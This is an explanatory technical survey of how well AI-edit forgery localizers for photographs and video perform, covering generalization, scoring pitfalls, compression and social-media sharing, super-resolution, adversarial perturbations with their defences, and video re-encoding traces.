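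A new source of pictures can reduce accuracy as much as a new editing method. EVP, another network in the test, lost 12 points on unseen methods in news photographs, and 11 or 12 when it moved from everyday photographs to news photographs edited with familiar methods. Averages over several methods also hide large differences. After training on news photographs, MMFusion had an AUC of 0.80 on news pictures edited with SDXL but only 0.48 to 0.52 on those edited with a FLUX-based method, HD-Painter or Adobe Firefly.

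Training on a large dataset can make a localizer worse on other material. In a test by Mareen and colleagues, MMFusion with its original training had an F1 of 0.72 on Photoshop edits. After training on the AUDITS news photographs, it scored 0.14 on Photoshop edits from the collection used in that test. The scores come from two studies that average F1 differently, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

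Nichols and colleagues tried four general techniques for making networks cope with unfamiliar data. SWAD, which averages a network's weights over many training steps, raised MMFusion's AUC by 4 to 7 points in all four tests with unseen methods but lowered EVP's in all four. MIRO improved EVP on familiar methods in news photographs but reduced its AUC on unseen ones from 0.816 to 0.764. A developer would therefore have to test each combination of network and technique.

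### Why a high AUC can go with a poor mask

Surprisingly, AUC was generally higher for small edits than for large ones. Nichols and colleagues attribute this to the networks' tendency to treat pixels as authentic, since most of a picture with a small edit is authentic. That tendency does explain why the networks marked few pixels on large edits but were usually right about those. It explains the AUC result less well, because lowering every score by the same amount doesn't change the ranking that AUC is based on.

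The arithmetic of AUC offers a better one. Suppose a localizer gives one high score to the whole edit and to a border of untouched pixels that covers 9% of the picture, and a low score to everything else:

| Size of the edit | AUC | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of the picture | 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.18 |
| 50% of the picture | 0.91 | 0.85 | 0.92 |

The mask for the small edit is nearly useless, yet its AUC is higher because the same error covers 9% of the authentic pixels in the first picture and 18% in the second. AUDITS counts any edit below 25% of the picture as small, so its results for small edits are weak evidence of how well localizers would find an edit the size of a distant traffic light.

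The surroundings of an edit raise another scoring problem, because diffusion editors often change them as well. AUDITS compares each edited picture with its original and calculates the mean squared difference at every pixel:

D = [(ΔR)² + (ΔG)² + (ΔB)²] / 3

A pixel outside the mask counts as ambiguous if D is above 0.0025. If colours run from 0 to 1, this threshold is a change of about 13 on the usual 0 to 255 scale. Ambiguous pixels still count as authentic, but with half the normal weight. If a localizer marks 50,000 pixels, 30,000 of them correctly, and half of the 20,000 wrong ones are ambiguous, the half weight raises its precision from 0.60 to 30,000/(30,000 + 10,000 + 5,000), or 0.67.

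Giving these changes half weight is a compromise between ignoring them and treating them as part of the edit, but a garbled street sign still gets the same weight as a harmless shift in brightness.

### Crude and convincing edits

Nichols and colleagues also had three people judge whether the edited objects in each picture looked realistic. Most of the three found the edits convincing in 1,905 cases and crude in 1,507. The four networks tested on these pictures did about equally well on both groups, with AUCs that differed by at most 2.3 points. A localizer can therefore miss an edit that a person would notice at once, so users have good reason to distrust it.

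A more tightly controlled experiment did find a difference. In *Can You Find the Edit When Nothing Looks Wrong?*, Zhuang, Yang and colleagues (2026) had the same editor replace the same object twice, once plausibly and once absurdly. For example, a cat might become another ordinary cat in one version and a cat with an extra head in the other. They used four recent editors, including FLUX.2 [dev] and Qwen-Image-Edit, on 6,500 photographs from three collections. They tested nine localizers on each collection, and the average IoU was lower for the plausible edits in 26 of the 27 comparisons.

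The gap was usually small in absolute terms because all the scores were poor. On COCO photographs, TruFor had an average IoU of 0.070 for plausible edits and 0.094 for absurd ones. No localizer averaged more than 0.29 on any collection. The gap might arise because the separate program that estimated the masks outlined absurd objects more accurately, but Zhuang and colleagues report that the gap persisted with alternative masks.

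The two studies measured different things. A crude edit in AUDITS looks badly rendered, while an absurd edit in the paired experiment can be well rendered but show something impossible. The paired experiment also compares two edits of the same object, which removes differences between photographs that could hide a small effect in AUDITS. It is the better evidence that localizers respond partly to what a picture shows, not only to forensic traces.

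### Marking the object instead of the edit

To test whether localizers simply look for objects, Mareen and colleagues used an empty prompt to edit the randomly placed rectangles in their dataset. These are the F1 scores on spliced edits:

| Localizer | SD2, objects | SD2, rectangles | FLUX.1 [dev], objects | FLUX.1 [dev], rectangles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAT-Net | 0.89 | 0.92 | 0.87 | 0.92 |
| TruFor | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.73 | 0.58 |
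| MMFusion | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.59 | 0.45 |

CAT-Net's scores show that the rectangles left a usable trace. Mareen and colleagues conclude that TruFor and MMFusion probably depend partly on objects or their outlines. But neither did worse on rectangles made with Stable Diffusion 2 (SD2), so the two models may rely on objects mainly when the forensic trace is weak.

Fine-tuning on fully regenerated edits of objects made the bias easier to see. In one test picture, the editor redrew a tennis racket, and the fine-tuned TruFor marked it fairly well. In another version of the picture, the edit covered a box in the background and visibly changed a sign. TruFor missed the sign and marked the racket again. Its training pictures contained no edited rackets, so it evidently learned to mark prominent objects in general.

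Adding random rectangles to the training data largely solved this problem. It raised scores on rectangles without lowering those on objects, and in several cases improved both. When trained this way, MMFusion averaged 0.77 on rectangles and 0.71 on objects.

### Masks that snap to outlines

Localizers built on segmentation models have a related fault, because these models learn from millions of outlined objects and an edit may not follow an object's outline. In *GAP-SAM*, Yan, Shan and colleagues (2026) found that a version of SAM 3 fine-tuned to mark edits often located roughly the right area but then expanded or shrank its mask to fit a nearby person, piece of furniture or road structure. They call this boundary adhesion. If someone changed only the writing on a truck, for example, a mask over the whole truck would misrepresent what was altered.

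Their first remedy is a new training set of about 551,000 pictures made with FLUX.1 [dev]. Some of its masks are random, and an edge drawing or depth map of the original photograph guides the generator so the new content keeps the original layout. Seven existing localizers all did better on unfamiliar test sets after training on it. But the comparison was with their published versions, so the gain could come from the set's size or newer editor as much as from the matching layout.

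The second remedy changes the network. GAP-SAM passes the questioned picture through an autoencoder, and SAM 3's encoder describes both the picture and its reconstruction. The program averages each description over all positions, which removes any information about location. A small network combines the averages into 256 numbers and uses them to adjust SAM 3's features *F*:

F′ = F(1 + αγ) + αβ

Here γ and β come from the 256 numbers and are the same everywhere in the picture. The strength α starts at zero, so training begins with SAM 3 unchanged. The adjustment gives the decoder evidence about generated pixels without pointing it to any particular object.

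GAP-SAM, which adds a branch to SAM 3 that receives a reconstruction of the picture, averaged an F1 of 0.76 on five unfamiliar test sets, compared with 0.69 for plain fine-tuned SAM 3. Giving the branch a second copy of the picture instead of the reconstruction brought almost no gain. On UltraEdit, a set of edits made from written instructions, GAP-SAM scored 0.498 and a retrained TruFor 0.490. Yan and colleagues show the reduction in boundary adhesion only through example pictures, so it isn't clear how much of the improvement comes from better borders.

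### Sky, ground and other background

If localizers look for objects, they should struggle with an edited sky. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025) built BR-Gen to test this in *Zooming In on Fakes*. Each of its 150,000 edits changes either an area such as sky, ground, wall or vegetation, or everything except a chosen object. Five published localizers, used without retraining, had an IoU of 0.052 or less. After training on BR-Gen, the same five reached 0.63 to 0.82.

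Cai and colleagues blame the older training sets' focus on objects, but BR-Gen also uses editing tools that the localizers hadn't seen. Another of their experiments suggests that the tools matter more. They trained networks on one part of BR-Gen and measured how many edited pictures they caught in another:

| Training edits → test edits | TruFor | NFA-ViT |
|---|---|---|
| Whole background → sky, ground and similar | 71% | 84% |
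| Sky, ground and similar → whole background | 67% | 91% |
| LaMa and MAT → diffusion models | 21% | 47% |
| Diffusion models → LaMa and MAT | 41% | 82% |

Changing the type of region between training and testing hurt performance much less than training on LaMa and MAT and then testing on diffusion models. The two types of region overlap somewhat, which makes transfer between them easier. The table also covers only verdicts on whole files, not masks.

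NFA-ViT is the network that Cai and colleagues propose for such edits. It tries to stop a large authentic area from drowning out a weak trace, and starts from TruFor's noise fingerprint, Noiseprint++. A noise branch compares the fingerprints of all patches in the picture:

A = softmax(QKᵀ / √d)

Q and K are learned descriptions of the patches, and d is the length of each description. For every patch, the program selects the 25% of patches with the lowest values in A, which are the least like it. In certain layers of the image branch, the patch takes in information only from these. Authentic patches therefore absorb features from the edited area, and the trace of the edit spreads across the picture. A decoder with learned weights for each layer draws the mask.

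NFA-ViT reached an IoU of 0.907 on BR-Gen, compared with 0.824 for SparseViT, the best of the retrained localizers. The spreading step added about 0.04, less than the decoder, which added about 0.07. All these scores come from test edits made with the same five tools as the training edits. The remaining failures include blurred borders in sky and sea and false alarms in forests, and most involve advanced diffusion models such as SDXL.

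### False alarms on untouched photographs

When Nichols and colleagues added untouched photographs to the news test that used familiar editing methods, MMFusion's AUC fell from 0.968 to 0.830. They also dropped the half weight for ambiguous pixels, which could explain part of the change. They suspect that networks learn to treat an unfamiliar image source as a sign of editing.

The BR-Gen results allow a direct comparison. The table gives the share of pictures that each localizer flagged as edited:

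| Localizer | Untouched, before training on BR-Gen | Edited, before | Untouched, after | Edited, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ManTra-Net | 17.8% | 6.9% | 14.7% | 76.0% |
| TruFor | 11.9% | 19.4% | 5.6% | 89.6% |
| SparseViT | 26.5% | 20.3% | 1.6% | 91.1% |
| NFA-ViT | – | – | 0.8% | 95.3% |

Before retraining, ManTra-Net and SparseViT flagged untouched photographs more often than edited ones, so a flag from either made it less likely that one of these photographs had been edited. The low rates after retraining were measured on photographs from the same three collections as the training pictures.

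The size of a false alarm also matters, because an examiner could dismiss scattered specks more easily than the large false masks that DINO-FIL sometimes draws. *SARIF* (2026), which describes another localizer based on Segment Anything, reports weak responses on untouched photographs that don't form broad, coherent areas. DINO-FIL's false alarm rate was 2.8% overall and fairly stable across sources. Freitter and colleagues found 1.9% on RAISE photographs, 2.3% on COCO and 3.2% on Open Images.

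These collections don't represent the photographs that current phones produce. Phones merge several exposures, smooth some areas and sharpen others before saving a file, which could create the local differences that localizers look for. Published tests rarely, if ever, report false alarms on phone photographs separately, so an examiner can't assume that a false-alarm rate measured on COCO applies to them.

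### What a fair test must hold constant

The nearest substitute is Uluirmak and Kurban's (2026) test of ordinary processing in *Image Forgery Detection under Generative and Composited Background Replacement*. They made 25,624 images from 2,485 photographs, keeping the main subject and changing all or part of the background. For each kind of edit, they also made an authentic control that went through similar processing with its content unchanged. If an edit used a diffusion model, for example, they passed the control through that model's autoencoder and then restored the original subject, as they did in most of the edits. All versions of a photograph share one file format and JPEG quality.

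A detector that reacts to the processing can easily tell edited pictures from originals, but its AUC is near 0.5 for telling edited pictures from their controls. Seven published detectors, used without retraining, had AUCs of at most 0.745 on this material, and none had a useful cut-off. B-Free, the only one designed for AI-generated images, flagged most of the authentic photographs that had gone through an autoencoder. After retraining, the strongest detectors reached about 0.95, though local edits and those made by SDXL and FLUX remained hard to detect.

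When everything except the subject had been replaced, the localizers tended to mark the subject. A network that looks for contrast can find the border between two areas without identifying which one was edited. The opposite error is also easy to overlook, because if every edit replaces the whole background, a network can get a perfect mask by outlining the subject and marking the rest. Uluirmak and Kurban therefore score local edits separately and count every pixel marked in an authentic picture as an error.

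The cut-off also has to stay fixed. Uluirmak and Kurban chose it on separate validation pictures, but 55% of those were edited, so the cut-off with the best F1 made weak detectors flag almost everything. They therefore also report results with a second cut-off that balances correct flags against false alarms.

A test of a new editing tool should change only the tool and keep the photographs, the edited regions and the later processing the same. A test of a new camera or image source needs the same editing tools and similar edit sizes for both the familiar and new sources. Uluirmak and Kurban resized every picture to 768 pixels on its longer side, which prevents detectors from using resolution as a clue but does not show how well they would work on a full-size file straight from a phone.

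## Do the traces survive compression, sharing and deliberate concealment?

Examiners often receive a copy that a messaging app or social network has shrunk and compressed. This is usually innocent, but it can remove the same evidence a forger would want to hide.

### How compression and resizing remove traces

A trace survives JPEG compression only if it is large enough relative to the rounding step. In one widely used table for brightness, the step for the finest wave pattern is 20 at quality 90 and 59 at quality 70. Any coefficient smaller than half the step becomes zero, so the cutoff rises from 10 to about 30. In a mid-grey area, a camera's PRNU pattern changes a typical coefficient by only about 0.7. It therefore survives mainly in the broader wave patterns, which have smaller steps, and where it pushes a value across a rounding boundary.

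An examiner who has the camera can add up these remnants over thousands of pixels, which helps explain why PRNU still worked at quality 70 in the tests by Lukáš and colleagues.

Resizing removes fine detail in a different way. Su, Tan and Huang (2025) explain the loss in *SDiFL* for pictures that a neural network shrinks, and the same argument applies when a platform shrinks a photograph. If each side is divided by *s*, the new picture can hold only patterns that repeat over at least 2*s* original pixels. Suppose neighbouring pixels alternate between 120 and 124, much as measured and calculated values alternate in a colour-filter mosaic. Halving the picture by averaging pairs gives 122 everywhere, and keeping every second pixel gives 120 everywhere. Both methods erase the pattern, and enlarging the picture can't bring it back.

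Resizing also disrupts the compression history. If a platform reduces a photograph to 80% of its width, the old 8-pixel blocks become 6.4 pixels wide and no longer line up with the new JPEG grid. This removes the regular gaps that double compression left in the untouched area, so the edited region no longer stands out.

Su and colleagues tested their localizer, SDiFL, at JPEG qualities of 90, 80 and 70 and at 90%, 80% and 70% of the original size. They compared it with TruFor and with CoDE, a localizer that revises its estimate for each pixel over several steps. SDiFL scored highest at every level, and the other two localizers' scores dropped sharply at the harshest settings. The paper presents the results only as curves, which show the ranking but not the exact loss at each quality setting.

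### Scores after sharing

The platform results are more precise. ImageForensicsOSN, a localizer from 2022, came with a collection of forged pictures that had passed through Facebook, Weibo, WeChat and WhatsApp. The table shows F1 scores that Su and colleagues report for two parts of that collection, CASIA v1 and DSO (100 spliced pictures).

| Test set | Localizer | Unshared | Facebook | Weibo | WhatsApp | WeChat |
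|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CASIA v1 | CAT-Net | 0.703 | 0.627 | 0.422 | 0.420 | 0.139 |
| CASIA v1 | ImageForensicsOSN | 0.509 | 0.464 | 0.466 | 0.478 | 0.405 |
| CASIA v1 | TruFor | 0.693 | 0.673 | 0.638 | 0.664 | 0.570 |
| CASIA v1 | CoDE | 0.723 | 0.699 | 0.701 | 0.697 | 0.629 |
| CASIA v1 | SDiFL | 0.732 | 0.702 | 0.680 | 0.705 | 0.664 |
| DSO | CAT-Net | 0.478 | 0.121 | 0.023 | 0.022 | 0.017 |
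| DSO | ImageForensicsOSN | 0.445 | 0.458 | 0.375 | 0.340 | 0.367 |
| DSO | TruFor | 0.910 | 0.674 | 0.478 | 0.389 | 0.446 |
| DSO | CoDE | 0.380 | 0.392 | 0.382 | 0.377 | 0.368 |
| DSO | SDiFL | 0.402 | 0.420 | 0.401 | 0.402 | 0.408 |

CAT-Net loses the most, as expected for a network that reads JPEG coefficients directly. On CASIA v1, it still works on images shared through Facebook but is nearly useless on those shared through WeChat. Heavier rounding by WeChat would explain the difference, but the tables don't show how strongly each platform compressed the files.

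A platform's effect on a detector's score varies between sets of pictures. Sharing through WhatsApp lowered TruFor's score by only 0.03 on CASIA v1 but by 0.52 on DSO. The DSO pictures are much larger, so the platforms probably shrank them more, and the pictures may also have had more fine detail to lose. On Columbia, another set of spliced pictures, CAT-Net's score rose from 0.79 on the unshared files to 0.92 after sharing through Facebook. The Columbia pictures were originally stored without compression, and CAT-Net was trained mainly on JPEG files, so sharing may have put the pictures into a form that suits it better.

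Su and colleagues say they calculate F1 by scoring both the predicted mask and its reverse and keeping the higher result, which an examiner couldn't do without knowing the true mask. Under this rule, an almost empty mask would get credit for its reverse, which marks nearly everything, so it could score as low as 0.02 only if the edits were tiny. The researchers therefore probably didn't apply the rule to every score, which makes small differences between localizers hard to interpret. CAT-Net's collapse is too large for this to explain, and a second study found almost the same CAT-Net scores on the shared CASIA v1 pictures.

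All these pictures are conventional forgeries, and the platforms may have changed their processing since 2022. TruFor and CAT-Net would probably have similar losses on the spliced AI edits they locate well in clean files, because they use the same kinds of trace to find both types of forgery. The scores cover only forged pictures, so they can't show whether sharing causes more false alarms on authentic ones.

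An empty mask is therefore weak evidence that a surveillance frame sent through WhatsApp is authentic. Asking the sender for the original file may help more than trying another localizer.

### Which localizers hold up best

On CASIA v1 images shared through WeChat, SDiFL kept 91% of its score from before sharing, CoDE kept 87% and TruFor kept 82%. On DSO, SDiFL's score was steady but low, at about 0.40 on all four platforms. TruFor lost much more of its score but still did better than SDiFL on three of them.

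*CBDiff* (Zhou, Pan and colleagues, 2025) tests a localizer that generates masks by diffusion. It starts from a random pattern of zeros and ones and cleans it up in steps, guided by the picture, its Noiseprint++ fingerprint and features from a DINO vision model. Different random patterns can lead to different masks. The program makes eight for each picture and combines them by a vote that takes confidence into account. Strong disagreement among the eight is meant to warn the user that the result is unreliable. Such a warning would be especially useful for compressed pictures, but the researchers didn't measure whether disagreement increases after sharing.

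On unshared CASIA v1 images, CBDiff's F1 was 0.80 or 0.82, depending on the size of the network. It was 0.77 after sharing on Facebook or WhatsApp, 0.75 after Weibo and 0.68 after WeChat. Zhou and colleagues write that CBDiff had the highest score in every case, but their table shows that MPC, another localizer from 2025, did better on Columbia after all four platforms, scoring about 0.95 against CBDiff's 0.83. MPC was also slightly ahead after Weibo and WhatsApp on NIST16, a mixed set of conventional forgeries.

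The researchers attribute CBDiff's robustness to the way it generates the mask gradually, but no experiment isolates that cause. CBDiff may instead be robust because it seems to depend much more on broad visual features than on the faint noise that compression removes. On unshared pictures, removing the Noiseprint++ fingerprint lowered the average F1 from 0.696 to 0.675, while removing the module that brings in the DINO features lowered it to 0.554.

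SDiFL also combines coarse and fine information, using the autoencoder from Stable Diffusion 3 to describe the picture and filters to isolate fine detail. In a smaller experiment on unshared pictures, the complete network had an F1 of 0.421. This fell to 0.342 without the fine-detail branch and 0.356 without the autoencoder branch. If compression weakens the fine-detail branch, the autoencoder branch may still provide useful information.

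However, broad features include object outlines, which survive compression very well. A detector's score could therefore hold steady partly because it tends to mark prominent objects instead of the edit. Repeating the platform tests with randomly placed edits would show how much this tendency contributes.

Another approach is to train on simulated damage from social networks. ImageForensicsOSN does this with a second network that adds similar noise during training. It kept 80% of its CASIA v1 score after the images passed through WeChat, slightly less than TruFor did. The training may still have helped, because the same network might have lost more without it.

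A localizer can also look for things that make no sense in the scene. In Li, Guo and colleagues' *Bridging Semantic Logic Gaps* (2025), a language model describes suspicious parts of the picture, such as an upside-down person in an underground train. The network gives the text less weight when it doesn't match the visual features. On unprocessed files from four conventional test sets, the average F1 was 0.74 with the text and 0.69 without it. Such a clue should survive compression as long as the scene is still recognizable. It helps little with the missing cashier, because an unattended register is plausible.

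### Screenshots and photographs of a screen

A screenshot saves the pixels a device displayed in a new file, usually at a different size from the original. The new file lacks the original's JPEG data, and resizing can weaken traces in the pixels themselves. A screenshot should therefore be at least as hard to examine as a resized copy, even if it is saved without further loss.

Photographing a screen or a print should do even more damage. The second camera adds its own colour-filter pattern and PRNU to edited and untouched areas alike. A match with that camera would identify the source of the second photograph, but not of the first. Shadows, reflections and perspective are more likely to remain useful if the examiner can correct for the angle of the second shot.

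### Generative super-resolution

Super-resolution enlarges a picture by generating plausible fine detail. People use it to improve old or blurry photographs, often with no wish to deceive. But much like full regeneration, it replaces the original fine detail, which holds most forensic traces.

Mareen and colleagues applied a popular super-resolution network to spliced edits from TGIF2. They compared the results, at the original size, with images processed by ordinary interpolation, which calculates new pixels from their neighbours. Interpolation lowered the localizers' average F1 by at most 0.14. Super-resolution lowered TruFor's from 0.78 to about 0.21 and MMFusion's from 0.69 to 0.18. CAT-Net's score, which started at 0.87, fell by as much as 0.80.

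The two treatments changed the pixels by similar amounts. PSNR, a measure that is higher when two pictures are more alike, was 19.2 decibels after interpolation and 18.8 after super-resolution. Both values are surprisingly low for pictures that should look nearly unchanged. If they are correct, the size of the change can't explain the difference in F1, and the generated detail must have caused most of it.

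The researchers also tested whole-image detectors on fully regenerated edits. These are some of the AUCs:

| Detector | No further processing | After super-resolution |
|---|---|---|
| PatchCraft | 0.95 | 0.48–0.53 |
| B-Free | 0.92 | 0.84–0.86 |
| SPAI | 0.86 | 0.73 |
| LGrad | 0.85 | 0.48–0.49 |
| UnivFD | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| SPAI-ITW | 0.65 | 0.78–0.83 |

PatchCraft had the highest average AUC before the treatment and did no better than guessing afterwards. A ranking based on clean files can therefore be a poor guide to which detector will work on enhanced ones. Interpolation changed no AUC by more than 0.03.

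Mareen and colleagues suggest that the more robust detectors respond to larger or more meaningful inconsistencies. Their explanation fits UnivFD, which uses a general vision model, although its accuracy was already low. It doesn't explain why SPAI-ITW, a version of SPAI trained on pictures from the internet, improved. The study doesn't make clear whether the authentic pictures also went through super-resolution. If they didn't, SPAI-ITW may have detected the enhancement, and it might flag an enhanced authentic photograph just as readily.

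### Adversarial perturbations

Counter-forensics is deliberate processing meant to hide an edit from forensic methods. Compression and blur can serve this purpose, but they affect the whole picture indiscriminately. An adversarial perturbation is aimed at a neural network. It is a change to the pixel values, usually too small for a person to see, that makes the network give a wrong answer:

X′ = X + ξ

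Here X is the edited picture, ξ is the perturbation and X′ is the version the forger releases. The edit looks the same in X′ as in X. The perturbation only has to change how the network responds to the traces, so, unlike compression, it doesn't have to erase them.

The threat depends on what the attacker knows. A "white-box" attacker has the complete localizer, including its weights, and can calculate how it will respond to any small change. A "black-box" attacker lacks this information and must learn from the localizer's outputs or rely on a similar network. Black-box attacks are generally weaker, but many research localizers are public, so white-box attacks on them are realistic.

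In *Active Adversarial Noise Suppression for Image Forgery Localization*, Peng, Tan and colleagues (2025) studied the white-box case, where the attacker knows the localizer completely. The attacker could use any attack method, and the defender didn't know which. They first tried simple defences, such as compressing, resizing or filtering the picture before running the localizer. These barely helped against one of two kinds of attack and helped moderately against the other. Sharing a forged picture on a social network may therefore weaken the attacker's perturbation but won't reliably remove it.

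To see where the damage occurs, the researchers compared 500 forged pictures with their attacked versions. They reduced the data for each picture to a point in three dimensions, so that similar pictures would lie close together. The two groups overlapped almost completely when the points were computed from raw pixels, but were clearly separate when they were computed from the localizer's internal features. Because the perturbation hardly changes the picture but greatly changes these features, the researchers designed their defence to repair the features.

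### A network that cancels the perturbation

The defence is a second network, S, that processes every picture before the localizer does. It calculates a correction and adds it to the picture:

X″ = X′ + S(X′)

Training has two stages, and the localizer's weights stay fixed in both. In the first, S learns to bring the localizer's features for an attacked picture close to those for the same picture before the attack. The researchers use features from the middle layers because early layers mostly describe simple texture and late layers have lost too much detail about position.

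In the second stage, S learns corrections that make the localizer draw the same mask as it drew before the attack, with its errors included. Peng and colleagues used this mask as the target instead of the true one because S might otherwise learn to improve masks on its training pictures in ways that fail elsewhere. S also trains on unattacked pictures so that it does little harm when there is no attack.

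They trained S on a single attack method and one collection, CASIA v2, and then tested it with six methods on other collections. The table shows F1 on Columbia, with the range across the six attacks:

| Localizer | Before the attack | Under attack | Attacked, with the defence | Unattacked, with the defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoDE | 0.881 | 0.005–0.132 | 0.827–0.895 | 0.852 |
| ImageForensicsOSN | 0.706 | 0.038–0.225 | 0.621–0.723 | 0.693 |
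| MVSS-Net | 0.677 | 0.017–0.215 | 0.547–0.605 | 0.611 |
| HDF-Net | 0.527 | 0.091–0.288 | 0.488–0.512 | 0.506 |

CoDE and ImageForensicsOSN held up fairly well after images were shared, but both fail badly against perturbations aimed at the detector. Robustness to ordinary processing therefore does not protect a detector against them.

The defence restores most of the lost performance, even against attack methods that S hadn't seen. Peng and colleagues say it recovers at least 90% of the original F1 overall, although MVSS-Net recovered only 81% to 89% on Columbia. The defence usually reduces performance only slightly on unattacked pictures, with CoDE losing 0.03 on Columbia and 0.04 on CASIA v1.

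Some localizers scored higher on pictures that had been attacked and then defended than on the original forgeries. On CASIA v1, for example, MVSS-Net's F1 rose from 0.43 to 0.50 after one attack and the defence. S was trained with the same attack method, which uses the true mask to calculate the perturbation. The perturbation may therefore carry information about where the edit lies. If S learned to use this information, the results would overstate how well it does against an attack that doesn't reveal the location.

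A larger uncertainty is how well the defence would work against an attacker who takes it into account. In these experiments, the attacker has full ("white-box") knowledge of the localizer and targets it alone, ignoring S, which processes the picture afterwards. S is also a neural network, and the researchers have published its source code. Someone who had a copy could try to mislead both networks together, and the scores in the table don't cover that case.

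### Attacks through a public base model

Keeping a localizer's weights secret may not protect it from attack if it builds on a public model. In *ForensicsSAM* (2025), Peng, Tan and colleagues examine localizers based on one such model, SAM. Developers often leave most of SAM's image encoder unchanged and train only small additions. An attacker can therefore use the public encoder to look for a perturbation that distorts the encoder's description of the picture. The localizer then receives the distorted description, even though the attacker has never seen its added parts or its training data.

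The researchers report that localizers built this way perform significantly worse under such attacks. FLAME could have the same weakness because it also keeps SAM's encoder unchanged, although its LAD map gives it a separate source of evidence.

ForensicsSAM's defence has several parts. One set of small additions to SAM's encoder learns to recognise signs of editing and is always active. A separate network examines each picture for signs of an adversarial perturbation and gives it a score between 0 and 1. If the score is above 0.5, the program switches on a second set of additions that correct the distorted features. In simplified form, a layer's output becomes

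output = original layer + editing additions + G × correction

where G is 1 for a suspected attack and 0 otherwise. The corrections learn from pairs of clean and attacked pictures, with a loss that penalises differences between their features. Unlike the network S, which changes every picture, these corrections leave a picture alone unless the detector suspects an attack.

Peng and colleagues report that ForensicsSAM resists various attack methods better than existing localizers. Their stated threat model gives the attacker only the public version of SAM, which makes defense easier than in the white-box case. It also excludes attackers who know about the perturbation detector. Such an attacker would have reason to keep the detector's score below 0.5, because the program would then apply no correction.

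### Making an authentic picture look edited

Processing can also make a method flag an authentic picture. Passing the picture through an autoencoder is enough to do this with some whole-image detectors, as Nebioglu and colleagues found with Corvi2023. It could happen by accident when an owner enhances a photograph with an AI tool, or someone could do it deliberately to discredit a genuine picture.

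An attack can also make a localizer mark pixels that nobody edited. Peng and colleagues found that one kind of attack made the mask chaotic, with both more missed pixels and more false alarms. The pictures they attacked were forgeries, but an attack could probably cause false alarms in a wholly authentic photograph too.

The main results for the suppression network don't show how well it would prevent attacks that make the localizer mark areas of authentic photographs, because they measure F1 on forged pictures. A separate test would need to attack authentic photographs in this way and count the false marks that remain after the defence. It would also need to run unattacked photographs through the defence to check whether it causes false alarms itself.

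ForensicsSAM's design is more useful here because it reports suspected perturbations separately from suspected edits. If the perturbation score is high, an examiner has reason to distrust the edit mask, whether it marks a region or is empty. The score doesn't show whether someone was trying to hide an edit or make an authentic image look edited. An earlier copy of the picture could help answer that, since it may predate the perturbation.

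## How are edits found in video?

An edit in space changes part of the picture across a run of frames, for example by removing a pedestrian from a dashcam clip. An edit in time changes the sequence by deleting, repeating, reordering or inserting frames, and every remaining frame may still be authentic. Replacing one spoken word combines the two, because the new lip movement covers a small part of the picture for a fraction of a second. Tayfor and colleagues also describe upscale-crop, in which an editor enlarges every frame until something near the edge falls outside the picture.

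For edits in space, a localizer produces a mask for each frame. For edits in time, it produces a start and an end.

### Traces of a second encoding

Video usually has 25 or 30 frames a second, and neighbouring frames look nearly alike. To save space, a video encoder stores only some frames, called I-frames, in full, much as JPEG stores a photograph. The encoder divides each remaining frame into blocks and looks for a similar block in an already coded frame, called a reference frame. It then stores the shift between the two blocks and a rounded version of the remaining difference. Predicted frames (P-frames) use earlier frames as references, and B-frames can also use later ones. An I-frame and the frames that follow it, up to the next I-frame, form a group of pictures.

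Editing software normally decodes a video and encodes the result again. Suppose the camera started a new group every 12 frames, at frames 1, 13, 25 and so on, and the editing program starts one every 15. Frames within each of the camera's groups share some rounding errors, because the camera predicted one from another. Frame 13 has different errors because the camera coded it independently. When the second encoder predicts frame 13 from frame 12, the prediction fits worse than usual, so the stored difference is larger. The same happens at frames 25, 37 and 49, so the size of the stored difference spikes every 12 frames.

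The spikes show that the video has been encoded twice, which is normal for any clip that someone has trimmed, exported or uploaded. A break in their rhythm is more informative because it shows roughly where frames were cut. If someone removed five frames between frames 25 and 37 before the second encoding, the spikes would fall at 13, 25, 32 and 44, with a gap of only seven frames around the cut. About one deletion in 12 would leave the rhythm unchanged by chance. The method also needs a regular rhythm, which some encoders don't produce because they start new groups at scene changes instead of at fixed intervals.

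Video compression makes it harder to find edited regions within a frame. Encoders such as H.264 compress different blocks of the same frame by different amounts, so an authentic frame already contains the kind of local differences that localizers look for in photographs. *VideoFACT* (2024) gives this as the reason general forgery-detection networks for still images failed on VideoSham, Adobe's 2023 collection of manipulated videos.

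### Flicker, motion and noise

Video also offers evidence that a photograph lacks, because the new content has to stay consistent from frame to frame. A program can estimate the optical flow, which is the motion *v* of each point between two frames, and subtract the earlier frame along that motion:

r(p) = I_t(p) − I_{t−1}(p − v(p))

In authentic footage, the remainder *r* consists mostly of noise and compression error. If an editor fills a gap slightly differently in each frame, the texture flickers and *r* grows. The flow can also reveal an edit, for example when a filled patch of wall moves differently from the wall around it. Water, leaves and moving shadows can cause the same mismatch in authentic footage, so it is only a reason to look closer.

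Noise can also reveal edits. Random sensor noise is new in every frame, and PRNU stays fixed to the sensor, so neither should follow the scene when the camera moves. Some removal methods fill a gap with background from other frames and copy its noise too. When a fixed camera films a still wall, random noise with a variance of 4 gives frame-to-frame differences with a variance of 8, while a fill that repeats the same pixels gives a variance of zero. Encoders often store a still block by repeating the previous one, which also gives zero, so the test works best on lightly compressed files.

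### AINPAINT and RelayFormer

In *AINPAINT*, Montibeller, Boato and Verdoliva (2026) provide a dataset for detecting object removal in video. They removed objects from each of 312 videos with nine methods and made nine versions of every result, some smoothed over time or compressed again. The dataset contains 25,272 edited clips and 2,808 authentic ones, all at 432 × 240 pixels. Although the total is large, the clips show only 312 different scenes.

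They also built two localizers on DINOv2. The first uses only the appearance of the frames, while the second also uses unusual motion measured by optical flow. Whether adding motion helps depends on the compression, any smoothing and how much the video differs from the training data.

*RelayFormer* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses one network for both photographs and video. The network cuts each frame into overlapping squares of 256 × 256 pixels, so it doesn't have to shrink the frame. A transformer processes each square together with two "relay tokens", short lists of numbers that summarise the square. The relay tokens from all squares in a four-frame clip then exchange information, which the network passes back to each square. It repeats this exchange layer by layer before a decoder produces the masks.

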